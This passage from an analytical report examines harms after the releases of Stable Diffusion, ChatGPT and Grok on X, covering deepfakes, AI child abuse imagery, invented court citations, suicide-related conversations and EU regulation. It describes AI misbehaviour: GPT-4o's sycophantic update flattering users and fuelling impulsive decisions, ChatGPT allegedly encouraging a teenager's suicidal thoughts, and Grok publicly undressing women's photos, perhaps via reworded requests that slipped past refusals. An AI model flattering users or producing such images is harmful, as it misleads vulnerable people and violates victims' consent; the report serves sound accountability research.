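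Only the first decision was to release a model. An assessment in August 2022 could have considered the later decisions as possibilities, but the people who made them had no duty to repeat the assessment, and some ran businesses that depended on the harm.

### AI images of child sexual abuse

In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. But analysts found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

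Open video models became much more widely available in 2025, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that AI-generated abuse videos increased sharply partly for this reason. The counts also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. Analysts record an image as AI-made only if its source or file data indicates this, so they may miss the most realistic ones. They also can't see what people keep on their own computers or share over encrypted networks.

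British children made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025 (CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*). Some of the images may have come from ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

This danger is unusually hard to test for before release because a tester in the UK who produces such an image may be committing a crime. The British government has moved to let approved bodies such as the IWF test models. Developers can also reduce the risk without producing anything illegal by keeping sexual material out of the training data.

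### What else people built

In late 2022, Stanford researchers retrained Stable Diffusion on chest X-rays and the accompanying radiologists' reports. The new model, RoentGen, produced artificial X-rays, and adding these to real ones improved another program's ability to classify X-rays by about 5%. Kapoor and colleagues say that open models let people work with sensitive data without sending it to a developer, and RoentGen is an example of this sort of benefit.

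Two hobbyists retrained the model on pictures of sound waves to make Riffusion, which generates music. Safety researchers needed the weights too. In 2023 Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published a way to edit Stable Diffusion so that it largely stops generating a concept such as nudity. Others can undo the edit with more training, but a company that hosts the model could still use the edited version.

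In the Oxford sample, about 90% of the 10,991 Stable Diffusion versions showed no sign that their creators meant them for sexual images or for depicting real people, compared with 69% of Flux versions. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers judged sexual purpose by the model's name. They also don't measure whether the versions without such signs were useful to anyone.

Some of these benefits didn't require a public release. The Stanford team and the safety researchers could probably have got the weights through a programme for vetted researchers, but Riffusion's makers and thousands of artists probably couldn't have.

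### How much risk did the release add?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that from closed models and older technology. They looked at research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that most of it didn't measure marginal risk. The table applies their six-step framework to Stable Diffusion.

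| Step | Sexual deepfakes and Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Someone makes a fake sexual image of a person they know, or of a celebrity, for gratification, humiliation or blackmail |
| Estimate the existing risk | Photo editors, face-swap programs and a few automatic "undressing" tools already existed |
| Examine existing defences | Websites removed images on request, and laws mostly covered sharing and not creation |
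| Look for evidence of added risk | Thousands of likeness models, and paid services built on open models |
| Ask how easily others can defend against it | Software that recognises known images doesn't catch new ones, and victims may never learn that an image exists |
| State the uncertainty | Nobody knows how many images people make privately, or how many they would have made without the release |

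The framework is useful here because it separates the risk Stable Diffusion added from the risk that already existed. People were making sexual deepfakes before its release in 2022, so the release accounts for only part of the nudify market. But few people could make a convincing fake in a minute with Photoshop. Hosted models were a poor substitute as long as their owners blocked requests for sexual deepfakes, which xAI later failed to do with Grok. On this evidence, the release added substantial risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor also judged.

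The choice of baseline matters, however. When Flux came out in August 2024, Stable Diffusion was already available, so a developer could have argued that another open model would change little. Suppose eight successive releases each increase the harm by 10%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but together the releases more than double the harm. Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, but someone also has to track the total harm.

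Flux seems to have been a substantial addition. The number of new "Celebrity" models on Civitai jumped in the month Flux was released and had reached almost 2,400 a month by December. By then, 44% of the site's new Flux add-ons depicted real people.

### Image quality or distribution

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, reports that older face-swap programs such as DeepFaceLab required substantial expertise, which limited who could make sexual deepfakes, and that newer image models greatly widened the scope and scale of the abuse. At least two older tools needed no skill, though, so better technology may not have been the main cause of that growth.

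In June 2019, an app called DeepNude let users turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its maker withdrew it within days, but copies of the code survived, and somebody used one to build a Telegram bot. By July 2020, people had publicly shared the bot's fake nudes of more than 100,000 women, according to the security company Sensity. Although the pictures were crude by today's standards, an easy interface and a low price were enough to cause widespread abuse two years before Stable Diffusion.

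| | Older image methods | Stable Diffusion and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| Users need skill | Face-swap programs | Running the model with an add-on file |
| Users need no skill | DeepNude and the Telegram bot | Nudify services |

The jump after Flux is evidence that the model matters too. Civitai already existed and people already knew how to make add-on files, but more of them did so once they had a model that made better pictures and was easier to adapt. Some newer models can copy a person's appearance from a single picture without an add-on file, which replaces part of what the sharing sites provided.

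If harm is a product of several factors, as in the formula from the first section, it is possible to divide up the increase using logarithms. Suppose that better pictures doubled the number of people who wanted to make a fake, and that easier access made ten times as many of them able to. Harm would rise twentyfold, and distribution's share of the increase would be

log 10 ÷ log 20 = 77%

Both inputs are invented, and no study has measured the real values. For offenders who avoid hosted services, the question may not have a useful answer, because they needed a model that could make realistic videos and that they could run themselves. The operators of nudify sites could probably give the best estimate for their own customers. They know how sales changed when they switched to a better model and when they cut their prices, but they have little reason to publish the figures.

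## ChatGPT: an existing model behind a free chat window

When ChatGPT launched, its model was not much more capable than ones OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI hosts ChatGPT, so it can cut off people who misuse it. But two of the best-known harms from ChatGPT happened without anyone trying to misuse it. Lawyers cited cases in court filings that the model had invented, and people in distress came to depend on it or talked to it about suicide.

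### A model that developers already had

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a version of GPT-3.5, a family of language models that developers could already use through OpenAI's API. At launch, OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions. OpenAI trained it with the same method but added conversations in which its trainers played both the user and the assistant.

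Heaven (2023) interviewed four of ChatGPT's makers for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been in the API for almost a year. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said that standard benchmarks showed little difference in raw ability between the models, but that ChatGPT was easier to use.

The biggest change was how people reached the model. ChatGPT was free, and people could use it without writing software or having OpenAI approve a project. They could ask for something in ordinary words and then say "make it shorter", because the model received the earlier messages along with each new one. Previously, only developers could get this effect, by resending the whole conversation through the API. The model had also changed, and Liam Fedus, another of the developers, said that the added conversations improved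 it a lot.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled that even before ChatGPT, people loved talking to GPT-3 on the API's test page, although it was terrible at chat (Inference by Sequoia, in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’ for Your Life*). He had expected an outside developer to build a good chat product first. OpenAI's rules may have discouraged that, since for a long time they barred many kinds of chatbot.

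OpenAI based its view of the risk on ChatGPT's similarity to older models. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that "we didn't think of this model as a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 was already in use and seemed safe enough. Staff and outside groups tried to break ChatGPT before the launch and found faults that GPT-3.5 also had. Schulman's biggest concern was that the model made things up, but limited tests suggested that it did so slightly less than its predecessors.

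That comparison covers the quality of each answer but leaves out how many people will rely on the answers. Even if OpenAI had estimated the number of users, its estimate would probably have been far too low. According to a Forbes report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company had decided that autumn to shelve the chatbot and changed its mind only in November.

### From one million users to 1.2 billion

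ChatGPT had more than a million registered users within five days of its launch. The later figures in the table count weekly users. Those up to July 2025 come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), and the October figure comes from Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. The 2026 figures are OpenAI's, as reported by the Chinese technology site DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

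| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | More than 100 million |
| November 2024 | Almost 350 million |
| July 2025 | More than 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | More than 900 million |
| December 2026 | More than 1.2 billion |

The number of people is somewhat lower, because one person may have two accounts or use ChatGPT on two devices without logging in. More than 100 million users now pay. Advertising helps fund free access for the rest, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*.

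### What people used it for

Chatterji and colleagues, six of whom worked at OpenAI, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages by topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context, so no researcher had to read them. The team checked this method against human judgments of publicly available conversations.

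| Topic | Share in mid-2024 | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Writing, editing and translation | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | 5% |
| Making or analysing images and other media | 2% | 7% |

Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total, mainly because existing users changed what they did rather than because new users were different. Early users also sent more messages over time, which Chatterji and colleagues attribute partly to better models and partly to people slowly finding new uses for abilities the models already had. An assessment of likely uses could therefore go out of date even if OpenAI changed nothing.

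Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. An earlier study had ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI, but it relied on posts from sites such as Reddit, where people may be more likely to describe unusual uses. Still, ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a 1.9% share is about 50 million messages a day.

The study is much better evidence about ordinary use than about harm, because its results would mostly miss people such as banned scammers and distressed 16-year-olds. The researchers left out users who gave their age as under 18, accounts that OpenAI had banned, and conversations that users had deleted. They also left out people who used ChatGPT without logging in or who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

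### What the GPT-4 card foresaw

In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and offered it to ChatGPT's paying customers. More than 50 outside experts had helped test it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists twelve areas of risk, including disinformation, weapons, cybersecurity, privacy, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact by the model) and overreliance. ChatGPT had been public for more than three months by then, so the card is less purely a forecast than OpenAI's documents on GPT-2.

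| Later use or harm | What the card had on it |
|---|---|
| Asking for facts | Foreseen, with measurements of hallucination |
| Asking for advice on unfamiliar subjects | Foreseen under overreliance, since users may not notice mistakes |
| Help with writing | Foreseen as a benefit to workers |
| Invented court cases | The mechanism foreseen under hallucination and overreliance |
| Conversations about suicide | Partly foreseen, as advice or encouragement that testers could draw out |
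| Emotional dependence | Not one of the twelve areas, but developers should take care with the model's apparent personality |
| Flattery | A footnote on "sycophancy", the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer |

The section on overreliance is impressive in hindsight. OpenAI expected the problem to grow with "model capability and reach", so it had considered distribution. It also warned that false answers can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because people stop checking them.

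A more accurate model can mislead people more often if they catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model is wrong 20% of the time and users catch nine out of ten errors. Then 2% of its answers mislead someone. If a better model is wrong only 10% of the time but users catch only half of its errors, 5% of its answers mislead someone. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world. That was progress, but to know whether fewer people would be misled, OpenAI would also have had to measure how often users checked the answers.

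### Invented cases in court

A lawyer had already made this mistake two weeks before the card came out. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca in New York over an injury from a serving cart. On 1 March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing several court decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had gotten the cases from ChatGPT. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. In June the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

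These undisputed facts come from the court's ruling. Schwartz told the court he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine. Many others use it as one, since Chatterji and colleagues found that seeking information on ChatGPT is a close substitute for web search. A search engine may return irrelevant cases, but they usually exist.

Similar filings kept appearing, including from people representing themselves. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court decisions worldwide that dealt with material invented by AI tools. His list includes only cases that somebody noticed, and it doesn't show how many people used such tools without trouble. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, free help with a legal document may be very valuable even if they have to check every citation.

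A misuse assessment has no obvious place for this harm. Schwartz wasn't an attacker, and a filter for malicious requests would have let him through, because asking for relevant cases is legitimate. OpenAI knew about the fault when it released ChatGPT. In the launch announcement, it listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers first among ChatGPT's limitations and asked users to report harmful answers that came up in normal use. OpenAI relied on a warning, which was not enough even for a professional with a duty to check.

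### Rare conversations among 800 million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month. The last column shows how many users the same shares would represent today.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million | Among 1.2 billion, if the share is unchanged |
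|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |

In a trial with 1,000 users, OpenAI could expect one or two people in each of the first two rows, and might easily see none. If ChatGPT responds badly to 1% of the 1.2 million users in the first row, that is 12,000 people a week.

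The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The shares are also uncertain, because even a good detector produces many false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose 1,000 people out of a million are suicidal. A detector correctly flags 900 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, or 999 people. The estimated share would be 0.19%, while the true share is 0.1%, and more than half of the people flagged would not be suicidal. OpenAI said its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

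These figures also do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. About 5% of American adults report having seriously thought about suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people who have had such thoughts. Some may tell a chatbot what they would tell nobody else, and a good answer could direct them to a crisis line. The figures show how many people ChatGPT's answers might help or harm.

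The evidence of actual harm is harder to assess. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death by encouraging his suicidal thoughts, discouraging him from confiding in his family and giving him information about methods. OpenAI does not dispute that he used ChatGPT, but it denies that the chatbot caused his death and says that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. Other families have filed similar lawsuits.

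OpenAI has separately acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated how serious it was. A test made of single questions would miss the breakdown in long conversations. It would also reveal little about dependence, which develops over many conversations.

OpenAI's standard safety tests had long covered suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies only in October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. It also changed the product around the model by adding reminders to take breaks, sending some sensitive conversations to different models, and letting parents set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT (OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025)).

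### The GPT-4o update as a test

Someone could object that distribution didn't cause these problems, because the model made up cases and told people what they wanted to hear, and a better-behaved model would have been harmless however many people used it. An episode in April 2025 offers a way to test this objection, because OpenAI changed the model's behaviour and then changed it back while access stayed the same.

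On 24 and 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks failed to stop a sycophantic update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released the update. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and other researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance. Its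 safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

The objection is partly right. ChatGPT's price, interface and roughly 500 million weekly users stayed about the same throughout those few days, so the change in behaviour must have come from the model. A test for sycophancy might well have caught it. OpenAI estimated that another update in October 2025, which also left access unchanged, reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI set the standard for a satisfactory response and measured the result itself, but an improvement that large is hard to attribute to self-assessment alone.

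Still, restoring the old version removed only the extra flattery, and the estimates of attachment and suicidal conversations come from six months later. The number of users also matters. If the share of bad responses falls by 65% but the number of users in distress triples, the total number of bad responses rises slightly (0.35 × 3 = 1.05). ChatGPT's weekly users more than tripled between November 2023 and November 2024.

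The way people used ChatGPT also made flattery more dangerous. OpenAI said users had started asking for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a main focus of its safety work. Flattery about a spreadsheet is mostly annoying, but it could seriously harm someone deciding whether to stop taking their medication.

The way the model was distributed also helped shape its behaviour. The April update included training on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave in the chat window. OpenAI thinks this probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

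## Grok on X: image editing in public replies

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Any X user can tag Grok's account in a post and get a reply that everyone can see, whereas ChatGPT's answers normally go only to the person who asked. In the last days of 2025, huge numbers of people began using these public replies to edit photographs on the site so that women, and sometimes children, appeared undressed.

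### From a new feature to two limits

X has built Grok into its service in various ways since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that interest surged on 31 December, as they reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. That day, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini and another of a rocket topped with a woman's undressed body.

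Most of the January dates below come from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by a European non-profit organisation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X launches the editing feature |
| 31 December | Musk posts the bikini picture |
| 2 January 2026 | French authorities open an investigation |
| 8 or 9 January (sources differ) | X limits Grok's image-making on the site to paying users |
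| 12 January | The British regulator Ofcom opens an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 or 15 January | X announces that Grok's account will no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing |

Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. The new feature and Musk's publicity probably both contributed, though requests to undress people had also been increasing throughout December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, put the total at about 4.6 million for the eleven days from 29 December, which leaves roughly 200,000 for the two days before Musk's posts. If the two totals are comparable, Grok posted about 15,000 images a day in the week before the launch, 100,000 a day in the feature's first two days, and almost 500,000 a day after that. These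 daily figures are rough because they come from subtracting rounded numbers from two sources.

The first limit, unlike the second, changed who could use Grok's image tools. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before it and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed to keep access, the number of images would have fallen by 78%, although Grok would still have made the same kinds of images for anyone who paid.

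The second limit changed what Grok would make. Around half of the images in AI Forensics' sample from late December showed people in minimal clothing, but by 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. Afterwards Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, although it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither limit covered Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Some of those images were far more explicit than anything Grok's account had posted on X.

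### What was new

Before Grok offered anything similar, a person could easily get a fake nude of a colleague from nudify services built on open weights, which already had tens of millions of visitors a month. But they had to find a website, upload the photograph and decide whether to show anyone the result. On X, they could write a few words under the colleague's own post, and Grok would publish the altered picture in the same thread, where she and her followers would see it.

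AI Forensics found that 95% of posts tagging Grok were replies to other people's posts. Imran Ahmed, who runs the CCDH, said earlier tools "have never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration" of Grok on X. In *Woman felt 'dehumanised'*, Cress reported that a woman whose photograph Grok altered told the BBC she felt "dehumanised and reduced into a sexual stereotype".

Public requests also showed other people what to ask for. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, in which users coached each other on wording and suggested changes to each other's pictures. In terms of the formula from the first section, the replies probably raised the share of people who tried, the chance that an attempt worked, and the number of people who saw each result.

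Each picture probably did less damage on average than one from a nudify service, because most of the pictures on X did not show nudity. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok posted about 40 times as many sexualised images of women in nine days, but the two counts are hard to compare because a still picture of someone in a bikini is very different from a pornographic video.

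404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) describes the abuse as an escalation of what had gone on at X for years. Oliver Marsh, who leads technical research at AlgorithmWatch, points out that the problem on X went well beyond Grok (Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*). He also says X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into it.

Publishing the images made the abuse easy to see. Researchers could count them within days, and X imposed its second limit about two weeks after Musk's post. But nobody outside xAI could count what people were making on Grok's own website.

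### Two estimates and their margins

The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women from 31 December to 8 January. It got the total number of images, 4.4 million, from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. It then ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively concluded that at least 41% of the images were probably sexualised images of women, and the estimate applies that share to the 4.4 million total.

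To count sexualised images of men, women and children over eleven days, the CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images and had an AI model classify the sample. The first three columns of figures give its results, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The last column adds the range that chance alone would allow.

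| | Found in the sample | Share | Estimate for all images | 95% range from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised, adults and children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised, likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | About 19,000 to 28,000 |

Each image in the sample stands for about 231 images on X. For a share p in a random sample of n images, the usual approximation is

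95% range = p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is about 1% of the estimate with 12,995 images but about 19% with 101, because a count that small can easily change by ten or twenty from one sample to the next. The figure of 23,338 is too precise, and "23,000, give or take 5,000" would be fairer.

The formula doesn't account for classification errors. The CCDH classified the images with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. According to Red Hot Cyber, the model scored 95% on F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds. False alarms and misses can roughly cancel out when two thirds of the images are sexualised, but not when a category is rare, as with OpenAI's estimates of users in distress. Wrongly flagging just 1% of the other 19,899 images would have added 199 false cases to the 101 images of children. The CCDH therefore checked by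 hand every image the model had flagged as showing a child. This removes false alarms but doesn't find images the model missed, so the true number could be higher.

The larger figure depends more on the definition of "sexualised". Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the CCDH included any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. It didn't look at the requests, so its total includes images of people who don't exist and of people who had agreed. For example, esports.gg's *How “Hey Grok” turned X’s AI into a sexualized free-for-all* describes influencers who joined the trend to attract attention. The number of images that violated someone's consent is therefore lower than three million.

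In the Dublin sample, nearly three quarters of the posts asked for images of real women or minors without their consent. Multiplying that share by three million would not give a reliable count, because the Dublin sample consisted of requests while the CCDH's consisted of finished pictures, and a few hundred posts may not represent the rest.

Two other counts support the general scale of the Times's estimate. In AI Forensics' sample of 20,000 images, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people were women. Multiplying the two gives 43%, close to the Times's 41%. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day in early January. The Times's estimate averages 8,300 an hour. All three studies depend on judgments about what is sexual,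 but all three would have to have overcounted for the true number to be small.

Removing posts was also slow and incomplete. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children that the CCDH had identified were still available on X. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct address of the image could still open it.

### What X and xAI said

xAI answered the BBC's questions with an automatic message that read "legacy media lies". Neither company responded to the Times. On 3 January Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Three days later Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced record levels of engagement on the site without mentioning the images.

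In mid-January X said that it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and "non-consensual nudity", and announced the second limit.

Grok made the pictures on xAI's computers and posted them from its own account, and xAI had a chance to refuse every request. AI Forensics found that simple requests worked without any need to trick the system. Grok is therefore a weak match for a camera or a photo editor, whose maker isn't usually responsible for each picture, although Musk treats it like one in his answer. xAI's terms also make users responsible for what they generate.

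### Three risk reports without Grok

X also had a legal duty to look for such dangers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including illegal content, violence against women and harm to children. The platforms must report on this every year.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) examined X's three annual reports and found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. According to AI Forensics, X recognised generative AI as a significant source of risk in its reports but did not name its own chatbot.

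One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread on X as a "low risk item", on the grounds that X's controls were managing the risk. The rating therefore seems to describe the risk that X thought remained after those controls. One of them compares pictures with a database of known abuse images, which wouldn't contain a picture that Grok had just made. The rating might therefore have been reasonable for uploads but badly wrong for images made by Grok.

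Vergnolle also found that X interpreted the protection of minors narrowly. The reports mostly discussed checking users' ages and limiting children's access to the platform. These measures don't protect a child whose photograph an adult alters.

Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and concludes that X should have assessed it, whether it is part of X's service or a related system. She rejects the argument that X might have relied on to omit it, which is that the Act regulates platforms and xAI develops the chatbot. If X could leave out a chatbot that posts on X itself, platforms could avoid assessing almost any risky function by assigning it to a sister company. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, has not yet decided whether X had to assess Grok.

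### The duty to reassess before a launch

An annual report does little to address the risks of a feature launched between reports, so the Digital Services Act also requires a platform to assess risks before it deploys a function likely to have a critical impact on them. This requirement applies even if the underlying model stays the same, so it covers cases where a change in distribution makes an earlier assessment out of date.

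On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal case against X. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, and whether X carried out a separate risk assessment for Grok's functions and sent it to the Commission before deploying them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

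The platform itself has to judge in advance whether a function is likely to have a critical impact. It would be hard to accept a claim by X that image editing was a modest addition to a chatbot that already made pictures. The feature let strangers alter each other's photographs on a site with hundreds of millions of users, and Grok had already had trouble with this kind of request.

The case was still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months later. That isn't unusually slow. The same day, the Commission published preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in a case it had opened in April 2024 (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). Meta had identified the risk in its annual reports, but the Commission's preliminary view was that it had not properly assessed the scammers' specific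 tactics. So X might have fallen short even if it had named Grok in its reports.

After the Commission issues preliminary findings, a company can inspect the evidence and reply. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It fined X €120 million in a separate case at the end of 2025, and in July 2026 it accepted the changes X proposed in response (Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026)).

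### The EU bans nudification tools

While that case continued, the EU amended its AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit acts without their explicit consent. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the ban covers general image generators and chatbots as well as specialised nudify apps, but exempts systems with adequate safeguards. These could include detecting abuse or designing a system to handle prompts safely (Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

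Under the new rules, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model such as Stable Diffusion has in effect made a new system and is liable for it. This protects the original developer from blame for every later change, but authorities would still have to find whoever made it.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services (European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). In January, Apple and Google had kept Grok's app in their stores even though they had removed similar apps from smaller developers.

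NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day into the ban, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too early to judge the law, but many of these sites have little to lose by ignoring it. The ban could work better against a company like xAI, which has offices, revenue and customers in Europe.

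It is less clear whether the ban would have covered most of the January pictures, because many showed women in bikinis or underwear and the ban concerns intimate parts and explicit acts. AI Forensics had warned that laws about "sexually explicit" images miss part of the harm, such as pictures edited to remove a Muslim woman's hijab. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

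### Neglect more than failed foresight

The same thing had happened on a small scale eight months before the surge. In May 2025, *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women's photos on X* (Maiberg, 2025, for 404 Media) reported that Grok was publicly altering women's photographs when users asked it to remove their clothes. Grok refused to show full nudity but replied to the women's own posts with images of them in lingerie or bikinis. Dozens of users seemed to be making such requests, according to Newcombe's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*. After the 404 Media report, Grok began to answer "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*.

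By the summer of 2025 this use was public knowledge, and Grok had refused at least some of the requests. It isn't clear why Grok complied again in December. xAI may have loosened the refusals, the new feature may have bypassed them, or users may have found that "put her in a bikini" worked where "remove her clothes" didn't.

xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. By signing, it committed itself to identifying risks from child sexual abuse material and from intimate images made without consent. The category of harm was therefore in a document that the company had agreed to follow.

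The safeguards would not have required new research either. *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, found that more than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade people. A filter could have caught many of those without affecting most other uses. OpenAI and Google already had stricter rules for their chatbots, as The Spokesman-Review noted in January, though people can get around those too. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

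This rules out the explanation that nobody had imagined the use. X and xAI may have ranked the risk low, since it wasn't obvious from a few dozen users in May that there would be millions of images in January. They may also have accepted the risk. X's first response in January was to restrict the tools to paying customers, which suggests it would tolerate some of the abuse, at least for a few days. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened, and different people at the companies may have known different things. X's annual reports are easier to explain, because if X had never assessed Grok, it had no assessment that could become outdated.

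The case is weak evidence that testing before release can't find harms caused by a new distribution pattern. A tester could have posted 20 photographs of consenting colleagues and asked Grok to undress them, using the same words users had used in May. That test would probably have taken an afternoon. It wouldn't have predicted 4.4 million images in nine days, because that volume depended on Musk's posts and on users copying each other, but predicting the volume wasn't necessary to decide that Grok should refuse.

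The Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Those documents could show whether anyone ran such a test and who decided to launch the feature.

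## AI agents: Claude Code and OpenClaw

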